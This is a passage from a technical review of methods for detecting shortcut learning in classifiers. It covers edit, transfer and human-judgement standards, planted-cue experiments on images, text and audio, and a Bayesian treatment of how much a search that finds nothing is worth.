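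A better check would include what *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* calls sensitivity tests, which make the smallest edit that should reverse the correct label. If changing "terrible" to "wonderful" reverses the prediction but changing it to "dreadful" has no effect, the classifier is probably responding to the word's meaning. If it relied on a shortcut based on the word itself, both edits would affect the prediction. The sentiment experiment used one training run of one model and only edits that kept the label, so it cannot distinguish these cases.

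The result also shows an error in the first step of UNMASK. GPT-4o was asked for patterns that weren't essential to the task, but it proposed the vocabulary of praise and complaint, which is relevant to the task. The later edits couldn't fully make up for this error.

The same pair of edits could help with a component such as Matena and Raffel's component 20, which scores highest on praise for directors and actors. A researcher could replace each name with "the director" or "the actor" and keep the praise, then restore the names and replace the praise with criticism. Measuring the component's score and the prediction after each edit would show which part of the text affects the score and which affects the prediction. If a component's theme is unknown, UNMASK's lines of code could supply candidate cues, provided the theme is simple enough to write as code.

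### Checking whether the cue predicts in other data

The transfer standard checks whether an association holds in data from other sources, so it can be applied without rewriting examples. If the metal token helps predict pneumonia only because of differences between certain hospitals, the association should weaken in data from elsewhere.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) expresses this as a number for each component. The task is to label prompts sent to language models as malicious or benign. Fomin combined 18 datasets totalling 105,000 prompts and used a sparse autoencoder to convert a language model's activations into features. A logistic regression then gave each feature a weight, positive if it counted towards "malicious" and negative if towards "benign".

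Most of the datasets contain only one label, so a feature can predict the label by detecting a dataset's formatting rather than malice. The datasets are easy to tell apart, since a separate classifier identified which one a prompt came from with 96.6 per cent accuracy.

To find features that depend on a particular dataset, Fomin retrained the logistic regression with each dataset left out in turn. The coefficient retention of feature $j$ is

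$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j},$$

where $w_j$ is its weight when training uses all the data and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight without dataset $i$. The minimum picks out the dataset whose absence hurts the feature most.

Take two features that both have a weight of 2.0 in a classifier trained on three datasets.

| Feature | All data | Without A | Without B | Without C | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
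| Stable | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.8 / 2.0 = 0.90 |
| Unstable | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.06 | 2.2 | 0.06 / 2.0 = 0.03 |

The stable feature keeps at least 90 per cent of its weight whichever dataset is missing. The unstable feature loses nearly all its weight without dataset B. If its weight without B had been −0.5, its retention would be −0.25, and it would count towards the opposite label.

Fomin classed a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights for each model, 14 (28 per cent) met this criterion for Llama-3.1-8B and 22 (44 per cent) for Gemma-3-27B. One of the Llama features had a retention of 0.03.

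That feature was also much more active on malicious prompts than on benign ones. Five more of the 14 features also met Fomin's criterion for this, which was being active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts. Someone who compared only the labels of the examples on which each feature was active could have mistaken all six for useful signs of malice.

The number of features flagged depends on the threshold. For Llama, a threshold of 0.3 flags 14 per cent of the top 50 features, and 0.7 flags 56 per cent. The measure also gets stricter as datasets are added, because it takes the minimum across them and the weight could fall on any new one.

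A feature can have low retention without being a shortcut. One dataset in the collection consists of attempts to obtain a secret password. If few other datasets contain such attempts, a feature that recognises them will lose most of its weight when that dataset is left out, even though a request for the password is a good reason to call a prompt malicious. But a feature could instead be tracking the identical introduction that the dataset gives every prompt, and its retention would also be low.

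Weights can also move between features that carry similar information, even when neither is a shortcut. When Fomin removed the 14 flagged Llama features, a standard measure of how well the classifier separates the two labels fell only from 0.867 to 0.866, so other features evidently supplied much the same information. The retention score is best read as a measure of how much a feature's weight depends on one source of data.

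Conversely, a shortcut that occurs in every dataset can keep its weight whichever dataset is left out. SNLI and MNLI both contain contradictions that crowd workers wrote by adding negation, so comparing them wouldn't expose negation as a shortcut. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* notes that the correlation is absent from text produced under more natural conditions. Whether negation fails the transfer standard therefore depends on the second dataset.

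Joshi and colleagues found a similar dependence when they measured how word overlap misleads BERT. On HANS pairs that overlap completely but are not entailments, BERT was right only 12.9 per cent of the time. On non-entailed MNLI pairs in which more than 80 per cent of the hypothesis's words appear in the premise, it was right 82.5 per cent of the time. HANS uses grammatical constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as certain uses of the passive. Some of BERT's failures on HANS may therefore come from unfamiliar grammar, so a poor result on new data is not enough by itself to identify the cue responsible.

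One could also compute retention for NPEFF components by training a logistic regression on their scores. Matena and Raffel built a simple classifier from such scores, though they used one dataset at a time. Retention would show which components predict the label across several sources of reviews, but not which ones the original model uses, because the weights would belong to the new classifier.

### Asking people which cues are irrelevant

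The most direct way to decide whether a cue is relevant is to ask someone who understands the task. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020) does this for single words. It calls a word's link to a label genuine if, all else equal, one would expect the word to help determine the label. In film reviews, "enjoyable" and "masterpiece" meet this standard, but "animated" and "spielberg" don't. A large weight in the classifier doesn't show that a word's link is genuine, since the name "seagal" had more influence than "failure".

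*Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2023) used human judgement on a much larger scale to look for shortcuts in classifiers trained on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Its components come from the last layer before the output, which represents an image $x$ as a list of 2,048 numbers, $\phi(x)$. The score for class $k$ is a weighted sum of these numbers plus a constant.

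Neuhaus and colleagues multiply each number by its weight for the class, giving $\psi_k(x) = w_k \odot \phi(x)$. They then apply principal component analysis to the class's training images, which finds the directions $v_l$ along which these weighted lists vary most. The contribution of component $l$ to the class score is

$$\alpha_l(x) = \langle \mathbf{1}, v_l\rangle\,\langle \psi_k(x) - \bar\psi_k,\, v_l\rangle,$$

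where $\bar\psi_k$ is the average over the class and $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones. The second factor measures how far the image differs from the average along the direction, and the first converts that difference into a change in the score. Adding up the contributions of all the components, plus a constant, gives the class score exactly.

Neuhaus and colleagues take a component's top examples from the training images of a single class. Those examples always share a label, so the label-tuned test would be useless here, and we need to check whether they share something else. For "hummingbird", the second component responded to bird feeders, which were visible in about 15 per cent of the training images.

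For each class, a person looked at ten components. Each came with its five top training images, heatmaps showing which parts of the images mattered, and an artificial image. To make the artificial image, Neuhaus and colleagues started from plain grey and changed the pixels to increase the component's contribution. The person marked a component as spurious if it met three conditions:

- The artificial image mainly showed an object that didn't belong to the class.
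- All five training images showed that object.
- The heatmaps were mostly off the class object.

This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. The person, a machine-learning researcher, marked 337 components. A second person checked those and rejected 15, leaving 322 components in 230 classes. The second check could not find shortcuts that the first person had overlooked.

An earlier study of ImageNet reported 630 spurious features in 357 classes, nearly twice as many. It used single neurons from a different model and classed a feature as spurious mainly by whether a majority of five people thought the heatmaps were off the object. Despite its larger total, it missed the bird feeder. Counts of shortcuts under the judgement standard therefore depend heavily on what people see and the rules they follow.

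### Finding the cue without the object

As well as using judgement, Neuhaus and colleagues searched about 9 million web images for ones that showed the cue but not the object. In ten photographs of bird feeders or similar red flowers with no hummingbird, the component added between 2.9 and 5.9 to the "hummingbird" score, compared with −1.0 to 2.2 for five random training images of the class. The classifier gave the ten photographs a probability of 0.78 to 0.94 for "hummingbird", and three other classifiers also chose that label.

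UNMASK removes a cue and keeps the true label, which tests whether the cue is necessary for the prediction. An unaltered photograph of a feeder without a bird tests whether the cue is enough to produce the prediction. However, natural photographs differ in many ways, so something else in the scene might also contribute.

Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 such images for each of 100 cues. They measured how often a classifier gives a higher class probability to a real example of the class than to an image with only the cue. A score of 1 means it always does, and 0.5 is chance level.

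| Model | Training data | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, the model used to find the cues | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.630 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.882 |
| BEiT-L | Larger ImageNet, then 1,000 classes | 0.921 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Larger ImageNet only | 0.943 |

The larger version of ImageNet has separate classes for some of the cues, including bird feeders, which may explain part of the improvement. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to ResNet50, because it was one of four classifiers used to select the images. An image entered the collection only if at least two of the four had mistaken it for the class.

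They also reduced the problem without retraining. Setting the marked components' positive contributions to zero raised ResNet50's score from 0.630 to 0.763, while its ordinary accuracy fell only from 57.4 to 56.8 per cent. This confirms that the marked components contributed to the mistakes.

Later methods rely less on people to find cues. Ravuru and Srivastava describe SpurLens, a 2025 method for language models that also process images. It compares accuracy on images where a cue is naturally present with accuracy on images where it is absent. They object that this measures a correlation rather than the cue's causal effect. They use language models to propose and check text cues, which also reduces human labour, but the sentiment experiment shows that people still need to judge whether a cue is relevant.

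Some methods require researchers to decide in advance which features are shortcuts. In *Quantifying the Task-Specific Information in Text-Based Classifications*, Zhu, Balagopalan and colleagues (2021) estimate how much information a task requires beyond its shortcuts. They train one model on a fixed list of shortcut features and another on the full text, then subtract the second model's prediction error from the first's. The list includes punctuation, word overlap and common words such as "I", "you" and "the", and a different list could give a different estimate.

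Zhu and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether common words are shortcuts or task factors. The pronoun seems irrelevant to the sentiment of "I like this movie" and "You like this movie", but in other tasks it can matter who is speaking or acting. Matena and Raffel, for example, found a component for Quora questions that differ mainly in "I" and "you". Whether it tracks a shortcut depends on whether those questions are supposed to count as duplicates.

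### Where the standards disagree

A planted actor's name fails all three standards, but the result is less clear for many other cues. The table shows the probable result under each standard.

| Cue and task | Edit | Transfer | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted actor's name, film sentiment | Shortcut | Shortcut | Shortcut |
| Water behind a bird, sorting by anatomy | Shortcut | Often not a shortcut | Shortcut |
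| Rating such as "4/10", film sentiment | Shortcut | Not a shortcut | Disputed |
| Negation word, natural language inference | Depends on the edit | Depends on the other data | Relevant, but not enough alone |
| Insults, toxicity | Shortcut by UNMASK's test | Probably not a shortcut | Task factor |
| Request for a secret password, malicious prompts | Not a shortcut | Shortcut if only one dataset has such requests | Task factor |

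The edit and transfer standards give different results for water in the background of a bird photograph. An editor can replace a lake with a forest without changing the bird's anatomy. But water will keep predicting the label in most new collections of wildlife photographs, because the correlation is what Steinmann and colleagues call "world-induced". Bell and Wang give a similar example from outside machine learning. The height of the tides and the brightness of the night both depend on the moon, so one can help predict the other, even though changing the tide wouldn't change the light.

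An edit can be a poor guide to a feature's relevance. Deleting "4/10" from a long, hostile review leaves the review hostile, but the rating is the critic's own summary of their opinion, so people can reasonably disagree about whether it is a shortcut.

Human judgement about which cues are spurious can also conflict with accuracy. Some ImageNet test images are labelled "puck" or "balance beam" even though cropping has removed the object. A classifier can label these images correctly only by using the surroundings, and Neuhaus and colleagues suggest that this is partly why their repair lowered ResNet50's accuracy. A person labelling the cropped picture would use the surroundings too, even though people would call them a spurious cue.

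Existing test sets may not match the standard a researcher has in mind. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) reports that MultiNLI doesn't meet its three criteria for a good benchmark of spurious correlations. It attributes the failure to the decision to use MultiNLI for this purpose, since the dataset's creators built it to test language understanding. It also warns that a benchmark's definition of "spurious" may suit one context and not another.

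The standard should depend on how people will use the classifier. Relying on the background may be acceptable for sorting more photographs from the same wildlife cameras, if the background continues to predict the species. The same reliance would be a serious fault in a system meant to identify waterbirds that have strayed inland, even if such birds are too rare to affect average accuracy.

Potential harm can justify rejecting a cue even when it transfers well. Suppose comments that mention a religion are more often toxic in every available dataset. The correlation would pass the transfer standard, but a moderation system that relied on it would wrongly remove harmless comments by members of that religion. Bell and Wang treat harm as a separate reason for calling a correlation spurious.

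## How often detection misses a shortcut known to be there

A detection method's sensitivity is the probability that it finds a shortcut that is present. Its specificity is the probability that it reports nothing when there is no shortcut. Researchers can't measure either on an ordinary classifier, because nobody has a full list of the shortcuts it uses. They therefore plant a shortcut by adding a cue to the training data so that it goes with one label. They confirm that the trained model relies on the cue, then see whether the method finds it. If the method finds the cue in 15 out of 20 such models, its estimated sensitivity is 75 per cent.

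Confirming that the model relies on a planted cue is essential, because training doesn't guarantee that it will. If the model ignores the cue, a detection method that finds nothing is correct.

### Explanations of image classifiers

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added a cue (a hospital's tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the images of one class in sets of hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. To check whether a model relied on the cue, they took images that lacked it and that the model had assigned to another class, added the cue, and counted how many switched to the cue's class. They compared models in which more than 85 per cent switched with normal models in which fewer than 10 per cent did.

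The first test used heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that seem to matter most to a prediction. On hand X-rays with the tag, the heatmaps from the shortcut models resembled an ideal one that highlighted only the tag. Average similarity ranged from 0.65 to 0.81 across four heatmap methods, where 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. However, heatmaps from the normal models also scored 0.46 to 0.61, so a highlighted tag was weak evidence that the model relied on it.

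Someone who doesn't know about the tag may look only at X-rays without one. On those images, heatmaps from three of the four methods differed considerably between the shortcut and normal models, with similarities of 0.35 to 0.39. That difference would help little in practice, because someone checking a model rarely has a shortcut-free copy to compare it with, and the difference doesn't identify the cue.

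TCAV, which tests a model's response to a concept, detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur when Adebayo and colleagues supplied examples of each. When the planted cue wasn't among the concepts tested, the results for the other concepts didn't distinguish the shortcut models from the normal ones.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The researchers warned some participants about possible spurious cues. The table gives median ratings on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

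| What participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV results | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, the heatmaps and TCAV results made people somewhat more doubtful about the shortcut model, but no group clearly rejected it. Seeing the influential training images lowered people's ratings of both models equally. Only the group given both a warning and the TCAV results gave the shortcut model a median rating below the midpoint.

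*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation and argues, more optimistically, that some may detect spurious correlations even when nobody knows the cue in advance.

### Nonsense words in text

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues ran a similar experiment on text. They trained BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network, on film reviews and on online comments labelled for toxicity. In one version, a single invented word determined the label, and in another, the order of two invented words did.

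In an example from Filippova and Ebert's (2022) shorter article, also titled *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, the text "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie" gets the label 0 because "zeroa" comes before "onea". If "onea" is missing, the review keeps its original label of 1. Neither word affects the label by itself, so the model has to learn the pair.

Bastings and colleagues confirmed that models relied on the planted words by using test sets where those words determined every label. Models trained with the planted words scored at least 99.7 per cent, while those trained on the original data scored 50 per cent. Nothing else in the texts therefore predicted the label.

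They then ranked the words in each text by their apparent importance to the prediction. The table shows the share of planted words in short film reviews that ranked at the top, meaning first place for a single word or the first two places for a pair.

| Method | LSTM, single word | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, single word | BERT, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient for each word | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
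| Gradient multiplied by the word's representation | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients, averaged between a blank text and the real one | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| LIME, which masks random sets of words | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.77 |

The best method for BERT was the worst for ordered pairs in the LSTM, where it found about half of the planted words. A developer who saw only one word of a pair highlighted and tested it alone would wrongly conclude that it was harmless, since neither word affects the label by itself.

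Small choices in the calculation also had large effects. For BERT, averaging the entries of a word's gradient instead of taking the gradient's length cut the share of single words found from 99 per cent to about 40 per cent. Bastings and colleagues think a similar choice explains why another group found planted words only 12 to 13 per cent of the time. A low detection rate may therefore reflect how researchers implemented a method rather than a limit of the method itself.

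These figures overstate how often a person would discover the shortcut. Every test text contained the planted words, and the researchers knew how many words to look for. The methods also score individual words, so they are poorly suited to abstract cues such as word overlap. Filippova and Ebert suggest combining the scores from many texts, which would help developers notice patterns without reading the examples one at a time.

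### Recurring sounds in audio

In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) combine explanations in this way. They chose five classes of sound and paired each with another sound that often accompanies it in real recordings. For each pair, they trained one classifier on clips with both sounds and another on clips without the accompanying sound. They counted a shortcut as learned if the first classifier did significantly better on test clips with the accompanying sound than on clips without it.

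Their detection pipeline has four steps.

1. **Find the important moments.** Divide a clip into segments of 100 milliseconds, silence different combinations, and estimate which segments most affect the classifier's output.
2. **Describe them.** Silence everything except the most important tenth of the clip, then have six audio-language models describe what remains.
3. **Look for repetition.** Give a language model the descriptions of 30 clips from each class and ask for five recurring concepts that set the class apart.
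4. **Check agreement.** Keep a concept only if it emerges from the descriptions of at least three of the six audio models.

The table gives results for the classifiers trained with the accompanying sounds. Recall here is the average of the share of target clips that the classifier recognised and the share of other clips that it did not assign to the target class.

| Class and accompanying sound | Recall with the sound | Recall without it | Concepts found |
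|---|---|---|---|
| Applause and laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | Laughter, applause |
| Car and male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | Male speech, car engine |
| Liquid and female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | Speaking, water splashing |
| Bird and wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | Bird chirping, continuous sound |
| Dog and clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | Dog barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |

Four of the five pairs met the criterion for a learned shortcut, and the pipeline clearly named three of them, a sensitivity of 75 per cent. With so few cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 19 to 99 per cent. The pipeline correctly found no clock for the dog classifier, which showed no sign of relying on clocks.

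The partial miss was wind, which the pipeline reported only as "continuous sound". One of the six audio models produced "wind", but the agreement rule, which protects against one model's mistakes, discarded this correct answer because the other models didn't produce it.

The evidence that the classifier relied on wind is also weaker than it appears in the table. The bird classifier trained without wind also had higher recall on windy clips (0.845) than on the others (0.762). Perhaps the windy clips were easier, which could account for almost half of the drop in the table. The evidence for the other three shortcuts doesn't have this problem.

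Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms, but their scoring rule was lenient. For a classifier trained without the accompanying sound, they counted the result as correct if the listed concepts included the class's own sound, even if the list also included others. The list for applause also included "beep", "crowd noise" and "explosion". Most of the applause clips were also labelled with crowd sounds, so "crowd noise" might be a real shortcut that nobody planted. Without a test of whether the classifier relies on it, it could equally be a false alarm.

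### Groups of similar heatmaps

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy, an older method, under harder conditions. SpRAy groups images with similar heatmaps so that a person can inspect each group and decide whether it reflects a sound reason or a shortcut.

Most of the training sets had only 800 images. In the most extreme of these, the cue matched the label in 98 per cent of images, which left eight images in each combination that broke the pattern. Every trained classifier got less than half of the test images right in its worst combination of label and cue.

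| Dataset | Task | Cue | Versions where SpRAy gave usable groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | Is the square bright or dark? | Background brightness | 2 of 2 |
| CelebA Smiling | Is the person smiling? | Strength of a watermark | 1 of 2 |
| CelebA Blond | Is the person blond? | Gender | 0 of 2 |
| Camelyon17 | Does the tissue contain cancer? | A hospital's colour tint | 1 of 2 |
| Follicles | How mature is the follicle? | Follicle size | 1 of 1 |

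SpRAy therefore gave usable groups in five of the nine versions. This is a stricter standard than noticing a shortcut, since Delzer and Bender needed the groups to label individual images for later repairs. Even so, some of the groups counted as usable contained many errors. In the successful version of CelebA Smiling, SpRAy put 30 unsmiling faces in the group with strong watermarks, but only six of them belonged there, and it missed four others that did.

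Delzer and Bender had to draw the groups by hand on plots of the data to get even these results, because automatic grouping almost never gave usable labels. They also tried many settings and knew which cue they were looking for. They doubt that someone without that knowledge could reproduce their results.

SpRAy sometimes found a cue other than the planted one. In Camelyon17, it grouped images by a black bar that covered part of some pictures, and in CelebA Blond it often grouped them by background colour. Delzer and Bender treat these cues as distractions, but the black bar appeared in only one class, so the classifier may have used it too.

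They also compared ways of repairing the classifiers. Counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistently effective, and it doesn't need labels for the cue. It makes small changes to an image until the classifier's prediction flips, and a "teacher" then judges whether the true class has changed. If it hasn't, the altered image goes into the training set with its original label.

On one version of CelebA Blond, where SpRAy had failed, the method raised average accuracy across the four combinations of label and cue from 76.2 to 87.2 per cent. The teacher in the experiment was another model, which Delzer and Bender had trained on balanced data. In practice, the teacher would have to be a human expert. The method made no difference on one version of Camelyon17, where average accuracy stayed at 75.4 per cent.

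### Shortcuts spread over many units

A search for a single "shortcut neuron" can fail because the information is spread through the network. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, measured this with a neuron spurious score. For neuron $i$ and $N$ images, the score is

$$s_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{\sum b_{ij}\odot m_j}{\sum b_{ij}},$$

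where $b_{ij}$ marks the pixels that the neuron's heatmap highlights in image $j$, $m_j$ marks the pixels that the cue occupies, and the inner sums run over pixels. If the heatmap highlights 200 pixels and 150 of them are in the cue, that image contributes 0.75.

One of Le and colleagues' tasks was to recognise skin cancer. In the training data, coloured patches appeared beside nearly half of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones. The researchers inserted patches into malignant test images. ResNet-18, a convolutional network, recognised 57 per cent of malignant lesions without a patch but only 37 per cent with one.

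Neurons in ResNet-18's last hidden layer had scores from 0 to 0.8. Some consistently focused on the patch and some on the lesion. Others, in the middle of the range, switched between the two depending on the image. Disconnecting the neurons with scores above 0.7 only raised accuracy on malignant lesions with patches from 37 to 40 per cent.

Retraining the final layer on balanced data worked much better, raising that figure to 71 per cent, but the average neuron score hardly changed. The network relied less on the patch but still had neurons that responded to it. Much of the shortcut therefore lay in how the final layer combined the neurons, which someone inspecting them one at a time could easily miss.

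Le and colleagues also examined a vision transformer, a network that uses attention to combine information from across the whole image. Its average score was only 0.23, compared with 0.40 in ResNet-18, and they couldn't find a clear set of neurons devoted to the patch. Yet the transformer did worse than ResNet-18 when the patch was misleading, recognising only 16 per cent of malignant lesions with patches. A search for high-scoring neurons would have missed this shortcut.

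A low score may be partly due to the heatmaps, which were more diffuse for the transformer. The score also depends on how much of the image the cue covers. A neuron whose heatmap highlighted every pixel would score 0.1 for a cue covering a tenth of the image and 0.8 for a background covering four fifths of it. Someone has to mark the cue's location first, so the score can only help explain shortcuts that people already know about.

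In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) studied blocks of layers instead of neurons. One of their cues was a clearly visible handwritten digit in the corner of a small photograph. They divided each network into six blocks and trained some blocks on images with the cue and others on images where the digit was random.

For ResNet-18, training on the cue raised the error on clean test images from 4.3 to 25.3 per cent. Keeping only the fifth block free of the cue removed 66 per cent of this extra error, and keeping only the fourth free removed 46 per cent. Across all six blocks, these reductions add up to about 144 per cent because the blocks work together and their effects overlap. In the opposite experiment, one block came from the shortcut network and the other five were trained on clean images. At most 5 per cent of the extra error remained,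 so the rest of the network could compensate for that block.

Their results also help explain why Le and colleagues' retraining worked. Retraining only the last block on clean images removed about three quarters of the extra error. The earlier blocks must have kept a lot of information about the objects in the photographs, which the last block had learned to ignore. A detection method that looks only for a component devoted to the cue would miss that the last block was ignoring this information.

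The best layer to search varies with the cue and the type of network. In a small vision transformer, the first three blocks accounted for about 81 per cent of the encoding when the cue was a digit, but only 16 per cent when it was a person's gender. When Delzer and Bender used SpRAy, late layers usually worked best, but on Squares a middle layer separated bright backgrounds from dark ones better than a late layer did. A search of a single layer could easily miss a shortcut that was clearer in another.

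### Cues and task factors in the same component

Another difficulty is that one component can contain both a cue and a task factor. Le and colleagues tried to remove the parts of ResNet-18 that represented the coloured patches. Afterwards, the network did about equally well on malignant lesions with and without patches, but its accuracy on those without patches fell from 57 to about 49 per cent. The removed parts apparently also helped it to recognise cancer. However, the procedure left the network with only 80 per cent of its weights, which could have caused some of the drop in accuracy.

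Components can also mix two concepts because the concepts usually occur together in the data. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this with artificial sentences that varied in sentiment, subject area, tense and voice (active or passive). They could make any two properties more strongly correlated, for example by including more positive sentences about science. They then trained several types of sparse autoencoder on the activations of two language models and looked for the single feature that best matched each property.

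They also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that learn to detect one property from labelled examples. The matches from the probes and one type of autoencoder got worse only after the correlation between the two properties reached about 0.5. An autoencoder trained on the differences between pairs of sentences remained stable even at a correlation of 1, though its matches were well short of perfect. The probes gave the best matches at correlations up to 0.9.

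The probes have an advantage because they are trained to detect a specified concept. Mueller and colleagues recommend such supervised methods when researchers can name the concept in advance. Sparse autoencoders are more useful for finding unknown cues, but their features matched the known concepts less closely.

If a cue correlates strongly with a task factor, a decomposition could also merge the two into one component. For example, Matena and Raffel's component 20 might combine directors' names with praise for directors, in which case it could not be classified as only a task factor or only a shortcut.

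### The record of sparse autoencoders

Most of the autoencoder features that Mueller and colleagues examined responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. Their predictions of a concept generally stopped improving at about ten features. If a shortcut is spread out similarly, muting the most obvious feature would leave most of the information in place. Fomin's 2026 experiment on malicious prompts fits this pattern, since removing the 14 features flagged as shortcuts made almost no difference to the classifier.

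Muting can also have side effects. When Mueller and colleagues changed the feature that best matched one concept, the model's representation of other concepts often changed too, even though the features had looked separate when measured only by correlation. So if muting a suspected shortcut feature changes a prediction, the cause might be a task factor that the muting also disturbed.

### How the label-tuned test would treat planted cues

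None of these experiments used the label-tuned test. In Adebayo and colleagues' hand X-rays, though, every training image with the planted tag belonged to the same class, so a component that followed the tag exactly would always pass that test.

The result is less predictable when the cue has exceptions. In one version of CelebA Smiling, 98 per cent of the faces with a strong watermark were smiling. If a component's top 16 examples were drawn at random from those faces, the component would pass with probability 0.72.

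Le and colleagues also used the Waterbirds dataset, whose training set has 3,518 landbirds and 55 waterbirds on land, and 1,037 waterbirds and 185 landbirds on water. By the same calculation, a component for land backgrounds would pass with probability 0.78 and one for water backgrounds with probability 0.07. The two components are parts of the same shortcut, and their probabilities differ only because the dataset contains more landbirds.

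### Why natural shortcuts may be harder to find

Experiments with planted cues usually make detection easier. Adebayo and colleagues kept only models that followed the cue more than 85 per cent of the time, so their results don't show how well the methods detect weaker reliance on a cue. In the study of actors' names, the effect of rarer names was harder to trace to particular parts of the model.

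Planted cues are also unusually distinct. The word "zeroa" has no other use, whereas the "3" in "3 out of 10" appears in many reviews where it isn't part of a rating. A natural cue may be related to a task factor. Follicles usually grow as they mature, so their size is a reasonable clue to their stage even though experts classify them by their layers of cells.

It is harder to remove the researchers' knowledge of which cue to look for, when to stop adjusting the settings, and which results to count as successes. Ravuru and Srivastava partly avoided this problem when UNMASK proposed most of the identity groups in the toxicity data without access to the identity labels. A stricter test would give investigators several models, some with no planted cue, without telling them which were which.

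Another option is to use natural shortcuts that experts have already identified. Delzer and Bender's follicle images are an example, since nobody planted the link between size and maturity. SpRAy's groups were accurate enough to use, but their accuracy was uneven. Among growing follicles, its "large" labels were correct 97 per cent of the time, but its "small" labels only 63 per cent. A classifier relying on size would be most likely to get the small growing follicles wrong.

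## What a negative result is worth

When people test a classifier for shortcuts and find none, whether they can conclude that it doesn't rely on any depends on the test. Four kinds of negative result are easy to confuse but support different conclusions.

| Negative result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A component is not label-tuned | Its rule, if it has one, probably isn't close to perfect on its top examples | Whether the model uses the component, and whether it tracks a shortcut |
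| Disrupting a component changes little | Predictions don't depend heavily on it while the rest of the model is intact | Whether other components carry the same information |
| Editing out a cue changes little | Predictions on those examples don't depend heavily on the cue | Whether there were enough examples to notice an effect, and whether the edit added something equivalent |
| A search finds no shortcut | Shortcuts of the kinds that the search usually finds are less likely | Shortcuts of other kinds |

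### Updating on a search that finds nothing

Bayes' rule shows how far an empty search should lower the probability that a classifier relies on a shortcut:

$$P(\text{shortcut} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{\pi(1-s)}{\pi(1-s) + (1-\pi)c}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability of a shortcut before the search, $s$ is the search's sensitivity and $c$ is its specificity. The numerator is the probability that there is a shortcut and the search misses it. The denominator adds the probability that there is no shortcut and the search correctly reports nothing.

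If 40 of 100 classifiers rely on a shortcut, a search with a specificity of 0.9 finds nothing in 54 of the 60 that don't. With a sensitivity of 0.75, it also finds nothing in 10 of the 40 that do, so 10 of the 64 negative results are wrong. A negative result therefore lowers the probability of a shortcut from 40 to 16 per cent. With a sensitivity of 0.2, the search misses 32 of the 40, and a negative result lowers the probability only to 37 per cent, which makes the search hardly worth running.

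How much a negative result changes the probability of a shortcut depends on the ratio $(1-s)/c$, where $s$ is the search's sensitivity and $c$ is its specificity. With a sensitivity of 0.2 and a specificity of 0.8, the ratio is 1 and the probability doesn't change, because the search finds nothing 80 per cent of the time whether or not there is a shortcut.

The starting probability matters too. For a classifier trained on SNLI, where the cues are well known, someone might reasonably start at 80 per cent. A negative result from the better of the two searches would then lower it to 53 per cent.

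### What planted cues establish about sensitivity

The calculation needs a value for sensitivity, which is usually estimated from planted cues. A method with sensitivity $s$ finds all of $n$ independent cues with probability $s^n$. If it does find them all, the 95 per cent lower bound on $s$ is $0.05^{1/n}$, the value at which that result has a 5 per cent probability. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the corresponding upper bound on the adverse event rate for small medical trials in which no patient has an adverse event.

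The last column of the table applies Bayes' rule at the lower bound, again starting from 40 per cent with a specificity of 0.9.

| Planted cues, all found | Lower bound on sensitivity | Probability of a shortcut after a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.55 | 25% |
| 10 | 0.74 | 16% |
| 59 | 0.95 | 4% |

Gilliam, Leigh and colleagues (2009), in *Pass-Fail Testing*, give the general formula for the number of trials. They wrote it for equipment that detects hidden contraband, but the mathematics is the same. By their method, establishing a sensitivity of 0.95 takes 59 trials if there are no misses and 93 if there is one.

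Few shortcut detectors have been tested nearly this often. The audio pipeline tested by Bolaños and colleagues clearly identified three of four learned shortcuts, which gives a lower bound of only 0.25 on its sensitivity. At that sensitivity, a negative result would lower the probability of a shortcut from 40 per cent to 36 per cent.

Gilliam and colleagues' formula assumes that the trials are independent and that the probability of detection is constant. Ten networks trained on one watermark from different random starting points are closer to one trial than to ten. Adjusting the method's settings after each failure also breaks the assumption, unless the record of trials restarts with each adjustment.

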